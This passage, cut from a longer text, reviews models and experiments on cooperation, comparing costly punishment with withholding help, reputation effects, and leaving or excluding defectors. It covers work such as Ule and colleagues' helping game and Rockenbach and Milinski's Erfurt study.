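| A donor tries to help but fails | 1/2 | Any | Nowhere | – |
| A refusal passes as help | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 |

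The punishing rule is stable however often donors fail to help by accident, but it does better than universal defection only if more than 5/7 of attempts to help succeed. The withholding rule is already stable when half succeed, so punishment is never the best choice for dealing with these accidental failures.

Punishment works well when defectors escape notice, but badly when cooperators get bad reputations. Kim and Murase compare the best policy with the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty", because donors help people they know nothing about and punish only those they know to be bad. When bystanders rely on hearsay, overlooking some defectors does little harm under the punishing rule, but false rumours about honest people can make the rule worse than no cooperation at all.

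The fading result requires everyone to have the same information about reputations, including the same gaps. In practice, a donor might help a stranger in good faith, not knowing that the stranger is a defector. Observers who do know could then think badly of the donor.

### If a donor's own reputation counts

In all these versions, observers ignore the donor's previous reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, let both donors and observers take it into account. They find six classes of cooperative norms that are stable when mistakes are very rare. The classes differ in what donors do when one of the two people has a bad reputation.

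| A good donor meets a bad recipient | A bad donor meets a good recipient | Stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Helps | *b* > *c* |
| Punishes | Helps | *b* + *β* > max(*c*, *α*) |
| Refuses | Refuses | *b* > 2*c* |
| Punishes | Refuses | *b* + *β* > max(2*c*, *c* + *α*) |
| Refuses | Punishes | *b* > 2*c* − *α* |
| Punishes | Punishes | *b* + *β* > max(2*c* − *α*, *c*) |

The first two classes correspond to the withholding and punishing rules. In the third, donors with a bad reputation can refuse to help a good recipient and still become good again. A donor who defects once therefore saves the cost of helping twice but loses help only once, so help must be worth more than twice its cost for the norm to work. Adding punishment to such a forgiving norm lets it work with smaller benefits.

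In the last two classes, donors with a bad reputation regain a good one by paying to harm a good recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as an apology, because the cost of the act restores the donor's reputation. The person harmed would probably not see it as an apology, so a norm can evidently be stable even if people would not accept it.

When mistakes are very rare, hardly anyone has a bad reputation and donors hardly ever punish, so all six classes yield nearly *b* − *c*. Punishment then has a real advantage, because it is stable under a wider range of conditions. As mistakes become more common, however, that advantage has to be weighed against the losses from punishing people who did nothing wrong.

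### Punishment that raises average payoffs

In the cases discussed so far, punishment helps only where withholding fails. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, describe a population in which some cooperation survives without punishment, but people earn more with it.

The cooperators in the model are "integrated strong reciprocators". If somebody helped them in the previous round, they help the next person they meet, whatever that person's reputation. If nobody did, they help recipients with good reputations and punish those with bad ones. Everyone else either always defects or always helps. Strategies that earn more become more common.

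Defectors can survive because reciprocators who have just received help will help anyone. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Without punishment, the population settles at half reciprocators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 0.75. If reciprocators can give up 0.5 to take 1.5 from bad recipients, their share rises to about 70% and the average payoff rises to 1.13, because the extra help adds more than the punishment takes away.

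But punishment also makes cooperation harder to start. Reciprocators who punish die out unless they initially make up at least 18% of the population, because a few punishers among many defectors lose too much payoff by punishing. Without punishment, the population reaches the half-and-half mixture even if reciprocators are rare at first.

The payoff of 1.13 is also well below the 2 that people would get if everyone cooperated. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, withholding without punishment can bring the payoff close to 2, so it may seem odd to compare punishment only with a population in which half the people defect.

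Sasaki and Uchida would answer that a fully cooperative population doesn't last. Their model has no mistakes, so without defectors nobody has a bad reputation, and second-order free riders who help everyone can spread by chance until defectors exploit them. They spread faster if tracking reputations costs even a little, because they then do better than people who discriminate. In a mixed population, indiscriminate helpers get a bad reputation for helping defectors, and reciprocators punish them. By Sasaki and Uchida's formulas, reciprocators in this example can bear a tracking cost of up to about 0.27 a round.

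In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, mistakes ensure that some people always have a bad reputation, as defectors do in the model of Sasaki and Uchida. Indiscriminate helpers waste money on these people, so discriminators do better. Punishment therefore has an advantage in Sasaki and Uchida's model partly because that model leaves out mistakes, which also means that nobody punishes a reciprocator by accident.

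Their norm also requires observers to have a lot of information. To judge a donor, they must know both whether somebody helped the donor in the previous round and the recipient's reputation. Participants in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues made little use of much simpler information.

### When people disagree about reputations

All these results assume that everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad, which Glynatsi and colleagues call "a strong idealization". If people form their own opinions, Anna may refuse to cooperate with someone she considers bad while observers consider that person good. The observers will then think badly of her, and if they refuse to cooperate with her, others may think badly of them.

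Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated this and found that individual errors can destroy cooperation under either rule. Gossip can restore it if people compare opinions often enough. The number of choices people see then matters too, because they share less evidence when they see fewer. Kim and Murase cite earlier work showing that when opinions are completely independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows the same rule.

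Murase suggests that costly punishment may be particularly useful here, because it could help observers distinguish people who enforce a norm from free riders, but leaves this question to later models. If observers consider someone good, fining that person would look worse to them than refusing to cooperate.

### Punishing a neighbour's neighbour

People might avoid the problem of reputations by punishing defection they see nearby. Wen and colleagues modelled this with players on a square grid, who each play a prisoner's dilemma with the eight players around them. In their model, "direct punishment" means paying to fine defectors among those eight, and "indirect punishment" means paying to fine defectors among the sixteen players in the next ring out. Players have no reputations, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

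In one set of simulations, cooperation died out without punishment. With a fine equal to a fifth of the payoff from mutual cooperation, punishing defectors in the outer ring (indirect punishment) led to more cooperation than punishing those in the inner ring (direct punishment), as long as each fine cost the punisher less than about a fifth of what it took away. Under indirect punishment, defectors at the edge of a cluster of punishers had more punishers within range. But each punisher also had more defectors to fine, so cooperation collapsed at a lower cost per fine than with direct punishment. Indirect punishment led to more cooperation only when both the fines and their costs to punishers were low.

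Players in this model either cooperate with all eight neighbours or defect on all of them, so they can't withhold cooperation from a single defector. The simulations compare two forms of costly punishment, but they can't show whether either is better than withholding.

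## What do people do when they can help, do nothing or harm?

Most experiments can't compare punishing defectors with withholding help from them, but Ule and colleagues gave people both options in the same helping game. Ohtsuki and colleagues expected punishment to be inefficient in this kind of game.

The 140 participants played in 14 cohorts of ten. In each of 100 rounds, the computer paired the members of each cohort at random and made one member of each pair the donor. A donor who helped lost 200 francs (the experiment's own currency) and gave the recipient 250. A donor who did nothing changed neither player's payoff. A donor could also pay 50 francs to hurt the recipient. This took 250 francs from the recipient in eight cohorts and nothing in the other six, though the recipient still saw that the donor had done it.

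The version with symbolic harm is a clever control because donors could express disapproval at the same price in both versions, so any difference in behaviour must come from the recipient's loss. But using it as the control also meant that no cohort played without a punishment option.

Before choosing, the donor saw the recipient's last three actions. For a small fee, the donor could also see what the recipient had known when taking them, which donors need to know to judge by standing instead of image scoring. Everyone was anonymous, so donors could not recognise someone who had once refused them. Hurting a recipient was therefore in practice third-party punishment.

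### Donors passed far more often than they hurt

Donors helped about equally often whether harm was real or symbolic. They hurt the recipient in 3.4% of decisions when harm was real and 1.1% when it was symbolic. With real harm, donors who didn't help were about ten times as likely to do nothing as to hurt the recipient. They preferred to do nothing even when the recipient's record showed unkindness to others, which is when one would expect them to punish.

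People seem to punish much less in this helping game than in public goods games, where players often fine free riders. Ule and colleagues suggest this is because refusing help, like punishment, singles out one person, so a donor can show her disapproval of a defector by keeping her 200 francs. They add that the prices may also matter.

Participants in a different game also used a partner's record to decide whether to cooperate but not whether to punish. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* describes two studies with a trust game, in which a player decides whether to rely on a partner who may then cheat. Players trusted partners less if those partners had been willing to cheat other people. Players who were cheated punished 47% of the time in one study and 64% in the other, and the partner's history of cheating others made no difference to how often they did so. These punishers were victims,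 so the result doesn't show what a bystander would do, but it suggests that a bad record leads people to withhold cooperation more readily than it leads them to pay for a fine.

People who know one another may be more willing to harm someone who has a bad reputation. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports on four rural communities in Colombia, where participants could pay to reduce the payoffs of particular neighbours. In three of the communities, people with a reputation for selfishness were clearly more likely to be targeted. In the fourth, a highland community, the link was weak and could have been due to chance. Harm could still be rare, since the finding concerns whom people harm rather than how often.

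### Who earned what

Ule and colleagues then asked which strategies earned the most. They compared each participant's choices in the first 90 rounds with seven strategies, leaving out the last ten rounds because behaviour changed as the end approached. They matched 52 of the 60 participants to a strategy when harm was symbolic, and 76 of the 80 when it was real.

*Defectors* always pass. *Cautious defectors* help only when their own record shows little helping. *Altruists* help everybody. *Rewarders* help people with good records and withhold help from the rest by passing. *Punishers* also help people with good records, but hurt some of those with bad ones. Ule and colleagues further divided rewarders and punishers by whether they judged others by image scoring or by standing. The table gives average earnings in francs per round, with the number of people in brackets.

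| Strategy | Symbolic harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 23.69 (5) | 6.16 (8) |
| Cautious defectors | 17.55 (4) | 14.23 (8) |
| Image rewarders | 14.27 (26) | 14.80 (30) |
| Standing rewarders | 11.29 (13) | 13.80 (13) |
| Altruists | 4.79 (4) | 7.51 (7) |
| Standing punishers | – | 6.36 (6) |
| Image punishers | – | −5.39 (4) |

(The numbers of people follow from the published percentages.)

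Plain defectors earned the most when harm was symbolic, but image rewarders did when it was real, and defectors then fell to near the bottom. Ule and colleagues conclude that generosity towards strangers "pays off, but only if unhelpful strangers can be punished".

The ten punishers averaged 1.7 francs a round, against 14.5 for rewarders. The paper's text gives the punishers' payoff as 6.4 francs, but that average covers only the six standing punishers and leaves out the four image punishers, who lost money.

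The cost of harming people explains at most about half of that gap. Even if the ten punishers did all the harming in their cohorts, at 50 francs each time, they would have spent only about 7 francs a round each. They may also have helped more than rewarders did, received less help or been harmed themselves. A loss of reputation plausibly contributed, because donors who judged by image scoring would have thought less of them for harming people.

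### Refusal did most of the work

Defectors earned 17.5 francs a round less when harm was real than when it was symbolic. When harm was real, donors who met a defector hurt him 12.8% of the time. Since players are recipients in half the rounds, being hurt cost defectors an average of 16 francs a round, nearly the whole difference.

But donors were already reducing defectors' earnings by refusing to help them. If we assume that defectors never helped or hurt anyone, their earnings imply that donors helped them only 18% or 19% of the time in both versions. Compared with someone who gives and receives help at the average rate, a defector saves about 120 francs each time he is donor and loses a little over 100 francs' worth of help each time he is recipient. He therefore earns slightly more than that person when harm is symbolic. Real harm takes another 32 francs each time he is recipient, so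 he earns less. Refusals then account for about three-quarters of what he loses, and harm for the rest.

Help in this game also gave the recipient little more than it cost the helper, who spent 200 francs to give someone 250. If it had given 500, the same pattern of refusals would have cost a defector over 200 francs per turn as recipient, and defection would have failed even without punishment. Something like this happened in Engelmann and Fischbacher's game in Zurich, where help was worth two and a half times its cost and players couldn't punish. So the "only if" in Ule and colleagues' conclusion probably holds when help costs nearly as much as it gives, but not for helping games in general.

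Donors can also be very selective about whom they refuse to help. Swakman and colleagues ran an experiment with the same payoffs but no option to harm. The most common type of donor helped 81% of recipients who had helped three times in a row, and 4% of those who had refused three times.

With real harm, cautious defectors earned 14.23 francs, almost exactly what rewarders earned. Donors hurt them too, but only 5.2% of the time. Ule and colleagues report that rewarders did better than defectors, but they combine the two kinds of defector, and nearly all of the advantage is over people who never helped. Real harm lowered the earnings of people with terrible records, but it gave no one a financial reason to care about other people's records, so it did not answer Leimar and Hammerstein's objection.

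### Better for rewarders, worse for the group

Rewarders moved to the top of the ranking mainly because defectors' earnings fell. The rewarders' own average rose by little more than a franc a round. Nobody received the 250 francs that a hurt recipient lost, so harm can make defection unprofitable but also leave the group poorer.

The reported rates allow a rough calculation of how much lower earnings were. Each act of help creates 50 francs for the pair, and each act of real harm destroys 300.

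| Francs per pair and round | Symbolic harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Created by helping | 0.600 × 50 = 30.0 | 0.612 × 50 = 30.6 |
| Destroyed by hurting | 0.011 × 50 = 0.6 | 0.034 × 300 = 10.2 |
| Total | about 29.5 | 20.4 |

On this calculation, real harm reduced the average pair's earnings by almost a third. The payoffs by strategy imply a smaller gap, 22.5 francs against 27.9, probably because they leave out the last ten rounds and the participants who fitted no strategy. Either way, the pairs earned well under the 50 francs they would have earned if every donor had helped.

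At these payoffs, one act of harm cancels the gains from six acts of help. To make up for harming in 3.4% of decisions, donors would have had to help about 79% of the time, instead of 61%. The low value of help again makes punishment look worse. Had each act of help created 300 francs instead of 50, helping would have needed to rise by only about three and a half percentage points to cover the damage, though that is still more than the actual rise of 1.2 points.

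### Does rare harm support cooperation?

Ule and colleagues argue that third-party punishment "can support human cooperation" even if it is rare. Their results don't show this directly, since people helped no more when harm was real than when it was symbolic. Defection didn't fall either. Defectors and cautious defectors together made up 17% of the classified participants with symbolic harm and 21% with real harm. A hundred rounds should have been enough for a deterrent effect to appear, given that fines raised earnings within 50 rounds in Gächter and colleagues' groups.

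Having a way to express disapproval may have raised helping in both versions. The closest comparison is Swakman and colleagues' condition with a small fee for extra information, where donors helped 51% of the time. But the gap of nine or ten points between the two studies is weak evidence, because helping varied by more than that between the conditions of Swakman and colleagues' experiment without a statistically significant difference. Donors also used the symbolic gesture in only about 1% of decisions.

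The argument therefore rests on earnings. Ule and colleagues reason that a strategy can last only if it earns more than the alternatives, and with real harm rewarding did. The statistics behind this are thin:

- Rewarders earned more than defectors when harm was real, with a P value of 0.068 over eight cohorts. (The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there is really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)
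- Plain defectors earned less with real harm than with symbolic harm, with a P value of 0.086. Only 13 people in nine cohorts were plain defectors.
- Defectors earned more than rewarders when harm was symbolic, with a P value of 0.044 over five cohorts. Even this looks too favourable. If there were no difference, all five cohorts would still point the same way 2 times in 32, or 6.25% of the time, so an exact version of the test can't give a lower value than that.

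The size and direction of the effect on defectors are still believable, because they match what we would expect from how often donors hurt them. The comparison between strategies is harder to interpret, because Ule and colleagues classified people by how they had played and did not assign strategies at random. Some of those who punished when harm was real would presumably have only withheld help when it was symbolic, and so been counted as rewarders. The rewarders in the two versions are therefore not quite the same sort of people.

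The reasoning about the long run also has a problem. Punishers had two of the three lowest earnings in their version, so they would be among the first to change if people copied whoever earned the most. Without the harm from donors, defectors would earn about 22 francs a round, and defection would again earn the most. This is the second-order free-rider problem, with rewarders as the free riders.

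One point in favour of Ule and colleagues' view is that the burden of doing harm would be very small if everyone shared it. The total cost of doing harm in these cohorts was less than one franc per participant per round. A population in which most people withhold help and each of them very occasionally hurts a persistent defector might be stable. The experiment doesn't show how to get people to share the job, and at these prices they would still be poorer than with symbolic harm unless they began to help more.

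### When punishers have a reputation

dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind (2013), in *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation*, point to an ambiguity in earlier experiments, including this one. A record that shows every action mixes a person's reputation for helping with their reputation for punishing. To isolate the second, they changed who does the punishing.

In their game, 163 students in Switzerland played in groups of seven to nine. A donor could give up 1 Swiss franc to give the receiver 2, and the receiver could then pay 1 franc to take 2 from the donor, which is second-party punishment. A screen showed everyone the receiver's punishment score, which rose by one for each refusal the receiver had punished and fell by one for each they had let pass. It never showed who the donor was, so players didn't know who the defectors were and couldn't withhold help from them.

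Donors gave more readily to receivers with high scores, and on average the extra help covered what the punishers had spent. But results varied widely among the 11 groups that played under these rules throughout, with the correlation between a player's punishment score and their gains ranging from −0.80 to 0.78. Punishers gained most in groups where donors distinguished most sharply between them and everyone else.

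After eight rounds, dos Santos and colleagues changed the rules in the other eight groups. In four of them, the screen stopped showing the scores, and players punished and helped less. In the other four, the old scores stayed on the screen but players could no longer punish. Helping fell there too, and donors stopped favouring people with high scores, apparently because they had favoured them out of fear of punishment rather than gratitude.

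Punishers may have done so badly in Ule and colleagues' three-option game because donors had little reason to fear them. In the Swiss experiment, a receiver could hit back at the donor who was deciding whether to help. In Ule and colleagues' game, a donor who refused to help a known punisher could not be harmed by that person in the same round, and might never be that person's recipient again. Gratitude was the main reason left to help a punisher, and the Swiss donors showed no sign of it.

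Fear of punishers was also easy to disrupt. In *Exposure to superfluous information reduces cooperation and increases antisocial punishment*, dos Santos, Braithwaite and Wedekind (2014) repeated the Swiss game with three groups in which the experimenter made needless announcements, such as telling donor number 7 to choose. Receivers punished refusals less often and help more often, and donors no longer responded to punishment scores. Overall helping did not change significantly.

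The same announcements also changed behaviour in a helping game without punishment, which 74 students played in Edinburgh. Donors still favoured recipients with good records, but they paid less attention to their own records, and both helping and earnings fell. Only three groups in each game heard the announcements, and the Swiss groups that did not hear them also served as controls in the 2013 study, so this is weak evidence that one response is more robust than the other. It is a stronger reason to distrust exact rates. If a few extra words can change how often people punish, another laboratory could easily find a rate other than 3.4%.

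## Does reputation replace costly punishment in group projects?

By adding a helping game to a group project, researchers can test whether refusing favours to free riders is enough to keep people contributing. Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, describes an experiment of this kind that he ran in Hamburg with Manfred Milinski and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck. They first published it in 2002 as *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*. (The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a resource that is free to all.)

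### Refusing favours to free riders

The 114 first-year students played in groups of six under made-up names. In project rounds, each player either paid DM 2.50 into a pool or kept the money. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among all six. A contributor got back only 83 pfennigs of their own DM 2.50, so keeping the money earned a player DM 1.67 more. In helping rounds, each player was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could pay DM 2.50 to give the recipient DM 4. Before the donor decided, a public screen showed what the recipient had done in earlier rounds of both kinds.

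Ten groups alternated between helping and project rounds, playing 16 rounds in total. Nine others played eight project rounds in a row and then eight helping rounds. Contributions fell over the eight consecutive project rounds, as they usually do in such games. They held steady in the alternating groups, which earned significantly more from the project even though players could not fine each other.

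In the helping rounds of the alternating groups, donors were significantly more likely to refuse someone who had just failed to contribute to the project. Players in these groups contributed more often than they helped one another, perhaps partly because contributing earned them a good record at a net cost of DM 1.67, compared with DM 2.50 for helping.

All 19 groups finished with four project rounds. About half learned at the start of these rounds that no more helping rounds would follow, and their contributions fell. The other groups were not told this and kept contributing. The possibility of being refused help later was therefore enough to sustain contributions for four rounds in which nobody could refuse help. Semmann describes contributions in the informed groups as dropping quickly to zero, but the graph of the results falls only to 35%, so many players were apparently still contributing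 at the end.

The threat of being refused help seems to work only once players understand it. In the groups that began with eight project rounds, donors later refused the worst free riders more often, but contributions had already declined. The same groups kept contributing in the final rounds if they thought more helping rounds might follow, and by that time they had seen what happened to people with bad records.

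*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a later experiment by the same team in which each player had two names. One name appeared in both the project and the helping rounds, while the other appeared only in some project rounds and so carried no reputation. Players contributed much more under the name that donors would see again. They did so whichever name they used first, so boredom or growing experience can't explain the difference.

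### Do donors have to be victims?

In the Hamburg experiment, a free rider cost each of the other five group members 83 pfennigs. The donor who refused to give to him was one of those five, so the refusal could have been direct reciprocity, a response to the donor's own loss.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested this with sessions of twelve students, who played the helping game in two groups of six. For the project rounds, each project group had three players from each helping group. Donors in the helping game therefore met some people from their own project and some from the other, and could tell which were which. They treated both kinds of recipient alike, including those who had not contributed.

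This is good evidence that people will withhold help from free riders who have done them no harm, although finding no difference doesn't prove there was none. Another experiment by Milinski's team supports this conclusion. Its players paid into a pool that funded a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody in the group lost money if someone gave nothing. Donors still favoured those who had given.

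Costly punishment seems to depend more than refusing to cooperate does on whether the person responding was the victim. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, victims spent far more on punishing a defector than outsiders did. If this difference holds in larger groups, bystanders could do much of the refusing but less of the punishing.

### A choice between settings with and without fines

*Egoism May Facilitate Cooperation* (MaxPlanckResearch, 2008) reports that the economist Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski expected players who could refuse favours to give up costly fines. They tested this prediction in 2006 with 144 students at the University of Erfurt.

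The students played in groups of eight for 20 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between two settings and then played with the others who had chosen the same one. In one experiment, both settings included a helping game, but only one allowed fines. In a second experiment, neither setting included a helping game, and again only one allowed fines. Reason's *Beat Me, Whip Me, Make Me Honest!* gives the rules for a full round:

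1. Each player received 10 units and decided how many to put into the pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally.
2. Each player received another 7 units. Where the setting allowed fines, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Players kept whatever they didn't spend.
3. Each player received 3 more units and could keep them or give them to another player, who then got 9. Donors saw how much the recipient had contributed to the project and given to others.

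A player could therefore make a free rider 9 units poorer either by refusing him a favour, which saved the player 3 units, or by fining him, which cost the player 3.

In both experiments, about 70% of players at first chose the setting without fines. Milinski guessed that they wanted to avoid punishment. But players gradually moved to the setting with fines, even in the experiment where they could have relied on reputation alone.

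| Setting | Contributions | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| No fines, no helping game | Collapsed | – |
| Helping game only | Slightly higher | – |
| Fines only | Almost twice as high as without fines | Common at first |
| Fines and helping game | Highest | Almost two-thirds lower than with fines only |

Players who had both fines and a helping game earned close to the maximum possible, according to Reason. Some of their extra income came from the helping game, which turned 3 units into 9. But gains from the group project alone were also highest when players could both fine others and refuse to help them, according to a graph in MaxPlanckResearch.

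A rough calculation shows how much the fall in fines could save. If all eight members contribute everything, the project earns each of them 6 units. Suppose they also spend an average of 1 unit each on fines, which is near the top of the range in MaxPlanckResearch's graph. Those fines destroy 4 units per member, or two-thirds of the gain. If spending on fines falls by two-thirds, the loss drops to about 1.3 units per member.

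### Why refusing favours worked in Hamburg but not in Erfurt

The poor result when the helping game was used alone is surprising after the Hamburg experiment. It also contradicts the simplest explanation for the fall in fines, that refusals to help had made fines unnecessary.

The payoffs may explain much of the difference. A player who never contributes earns less than one who always does only if the help he misses out on is worth more than what he gains by free riding. The table compares the two experiments with the reward-only groups in Rand and colleagues' public goods game, where each of the other three members could give a player 12 units.

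| Experiment | Gain from free riding, per round | Most help a player could get | Share of help a free rider must lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | DM 1.67 | DM 4 | 42% |
| Rand and colleagues | 12 units | 36 units | 33% |
| Erfurt, six players in the setting | 7.3 units | 9 units | 81% |

(About six of the eight players chose the setting without fines at first. The gain from free riding would be smaller with fewer players, because each would get back more of their own contribution.)

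Contributions stayed high in Hamburg and in Rand and colleagues' groups, where losing less than half of the available help was enough to make free riding unprofitable. In Erfurt, free riding would have been unprofitable only if donors had helped nearly every contributor and refused nearly every free rider, and donors in helping games are seldom that strict. Fines could do more there because every member could impose them, so five contributors could cancel the free rider's 7.3 units by spending about half a unit each.

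This calculation assumes that each player could receive one favour per round, as Reason's account implies. Sigmund mentions several helping rounds after each project round, which would have made refusals a stronger threat. Either way, the Erfurt result is weak evidence that refusing favours fails in general. Refusal fails when the favours are worth too little compared with what people gain by free riding.

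### Fewer fines, but heavier ones

Fines fell by almost two-thirds when players could also refuse favours, but each remaining free rider lost more to fines than free riders did when fines were the only option. Players often used both against the same free riders, so refusals did not simply replace fines.

These two results are consistent only if, when players could also refuse favours, there were fewer free riders or players fined contributors less often. If free riders received all the fines in both settings, there must have been less than a third as many of them in the combined setting. Both changes probably happened, since Reason reports fewer free riders in that setting and Sigmund says that players aimed their fines at free riders more precisely.

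The fines were probably heavier partly because the remaining free riders were more stubborn than average, having continued despite losing favours and risking fines. Refusing to help may have been enough for players who held back only a little or only once. According to MaxPlanckResearch, players fined only the most persistent defectors, but fined them heavily.

A free rider may also be fined more because there are fewer others to fine. If four of the eight members free ride and the group spends 4 units fining them equally, each loses 3 units. If only one free rides and the group spends 2 units fining him, he loses 6, twice as much for half the spending. Heavier fines therefore don't necessarily mean that the punishers were angrier.

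Imposing these fines did not improve players' reputations, because donors saw only contributions and favours. In a later experiment (2011), Rockenbach and Milinski examined how punishing affects a person's reputation.

### Why did players move to the setting with fines?

The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) presents the move as a preference for a society with both reputation and punishment, which may be too strong. Players who joined the setting with fines did not have to fine anyone, and may only have been looking for people who contributed. Cooperation was also failing in the setting they left, so their choice doesn't show that they would have preferred fines to a helping game in which people cooperated.

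The Erfurt players' choice is still better evidence for punishment than the choices in Alam and Rai's experiment, where people picked paid punishers and could expect to earn less as a result. The Erfurt players avoided fines at first but changed their minds as they gained experience, and players did earn more in the setting they moved to. Experience seems to matter a good deal. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that most people prefer rewards to punishment when they vote only once, before they start playing.

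It is hard to tell why the setting with fines earned more. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) explain the difficulty with such comparisons in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a review of 39 experiments. A rule can change behaviour by itself, as it would if the experimenter had imposed it. But when people choose the rule, those who choose it may already be more cooperative than the rest. The others also learn something about them from their choice, which matters to conditional cooperators.

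An experiment by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, which the review describes, suggests how large these effects of choosing might be. Players could choose between an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and a modified version that paid defectors less, though defecting was still more profitable than cooperating in both. In the second half of the experiment, around 60% of those in the modified version cooperated, compared with 10% in the ordinary one. The lower reward for defecting may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

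Fehr and his co-authors reported more direct evidence of selection in a working paper on groups that people could move between. The more public-spirited participants were the first to enter the two most efficient settings. In one, members could agree on a norm before punishing each other, and in the other, an elected judge could punish them. These early arrivals immediately established a norm of high cooperation, so later arrivals would have found it already in place.

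Something similar could have happened in Erfurt, where about 30% of players chose fines from the start. If they were mostly contributors, the setting would have done well in the early rounds even if nobody feared a fine. Selection explains the later rounds less well. Many players who had first avoided the setting moved into it, presumably including some free riders, and contributions still reached their highest level there. Reason reports that even stubborn free riders began to contribute when they faced both fines and refusals, which suggests that the threat itself changed their behavior.

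Selection is also unlikely to explain the high contributions in Hamburg or in Rand and colleagues' groups, because those players could not choose their setting. Refusals worked there without any fines. Most plausibly, then, fines in Erfurt posed a threat that the loss of small favours could not, while refusals added to the loss and let players fine less often. To measure each effect separately, researchers would have to assign people at random to the four settings. Rockenbach and Milinski let players choose, and those who chose between fines and a helping game may have differed from those who chose between fines and nothing.

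### What players in Erfurt did not have to choose

In the Erfurt experiment, the players who fined free riders had lost money to them. In a full group of eight, a free rider who kept 10 units reduced each other member's earnings by 2 units. Bystanders would probably have fined less, so the experiment can't show that a helping game would leave a third of punishment by bystanders in place.

Players could also both fine a free rider and refuse to help him. They imposed fines first, out of 7 units that they could not use to help anyone, and decided about favours later. A player could instead skip the fine and hope that someone else would refuse to help the free rider. In Ule and colleagues' game, donors had to choose between hurting someone and refusing to help him, and they rarely chose to hurt.

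The order of the stages could matter too. Players in Erfurt set their fines without knowing whether a donor would later refuse to help the free rider. If they had seen the refusal first, they might have decided that he had already been punished enough.

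## Does leaving or excluding defectors work better than punishing them?

The players in Erfurt could leave a setting, but they could not leave a particular free rider, who could choose the same setting as they did. Outside the laboratory, people can often use *partner choice*, which means choosing whom to interact with, including leaving or excluding a partner. The woman at the market can refuse the stallholder a lift and also stop buying from him for good. This extends withholding from a single act of help to the whole relationship. The stallholder loses everything she would have spent with him, and she loses nothing if another stall sells watches just as good.

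### What leaving requires

Someone who leaves a defector may not find a better partner. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) describes the conditions that most favour switching: many other partners are available, and people can learn about them and switch to them without any loss. Better partners must also be willing to accept the newcomer, and they may refuse someone with a poor record.

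Someone who can't leave a partner can only try to change the partner's behaviour, either by punishing them or by refusing to cooperate until they do. Biologists call this *partner control*. Refusing is less advantageous here than in a helping game, because both people lose the gains from cooperation while the refusal lasts.

Suppose two people who cooperate earn 1 point each per round, two who defect earn nothing, and ten rounds remain. A woman whose partner defects can spend 1 point to punish him or 1 point to find somebody else. If half the available partners cooperate, switching earns her 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points on average, and punishing earns her more only if it has more than a 50% chance of making him cooperate from then on. If nobody else is available, punishing is worthwhile if that chance is above 10%.

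Someone looking for a new partner may find that the people available are worse than average, because cooperators tend to stay together while people keep leaving defectors. This is bad for the person looking but good for cooperation, since defectors end up mostly with one another.

The option to leave also helps defectors, who can walk away from partners who try to discipline them and can exploit one stranger after another if their record doesn't follow them. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated the evolution of strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They nevertheless found that substantially more cooperation evolved when players could leave, partly because cooperators ended up paired with each other.

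### Victims who can punish or leave

*Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Barclay and Raihani, 2016) tested punishing and leaving defectors in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants could punish their partners in both conditions but could switch partners in only one. The defector's own partner chose how to respond, so the results concern responses by victims.

People cooperated more when they could leave their partners. This could be because they feared losing a partner, or because cooperators found one another, as in the simulations. When people could either punish or switch partners, they did each about equally often. Barclay and Raihani had expected people to punish mainly when they could not leave a bad partner, but punishment was more common when they could switch. Punishment did not make defectors more cooperative.

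Fear of retaliation probably explains this surprising result. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) mentions a pilot study in which participants could reward or punish a partner but then had to play with that partner again. Almost all did neither, and they said afterwards that they expected the partner to retaliate. Players who can switch partners can avoid retaliation by punishing and then leaving.

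But if a player fines a defector and then leaves, any reform benefits the defector's next partner, not the punisher. In other games, people seem to punish to save the relationship. In the trust games described in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, players who had punished a cheat later cooperated with him as readily as with a partner who had been honest from the start. Their odds of cooperating were 11 to 13 times those of players who had let the cheating pass. Whether people punish to repair a relationship or when ending it may depend on whether they can find another partner.

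Neither punishing defectors nor leaving them seems to be very effective at getting them to cooperate. Arai and colleagues studied 1,039 people in the United States and Japan, who played a trust game in which one player could send points to another and pay to punish a poor return. Of those whose partner defected, 44% punished. Players who had been punished sent fewer points when the roles changed and were more likely to punish in turn. The drop was largest among those who had returned 40%, which was stingy but still left the sender with a profit. Bone and colleagues' London experiment also found no sign that fines reformed defectors.

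Withdrawing from defectors doesn't necessarily reform them. Arai and colleagues cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which punishing a partner brought no more cooperation than withdrawing for one round, so the two were about equally effective at teaching partners to cooperate. The advantage of leaving is that it doesn't depend on the defector learning to cooperate.

### Voting out strangers on the strength of gossip

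A victim who leaves a defector is practising direct reciprocity. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied exclusion as indirect reciprocity, with 216 participants in nine sessions of 24.

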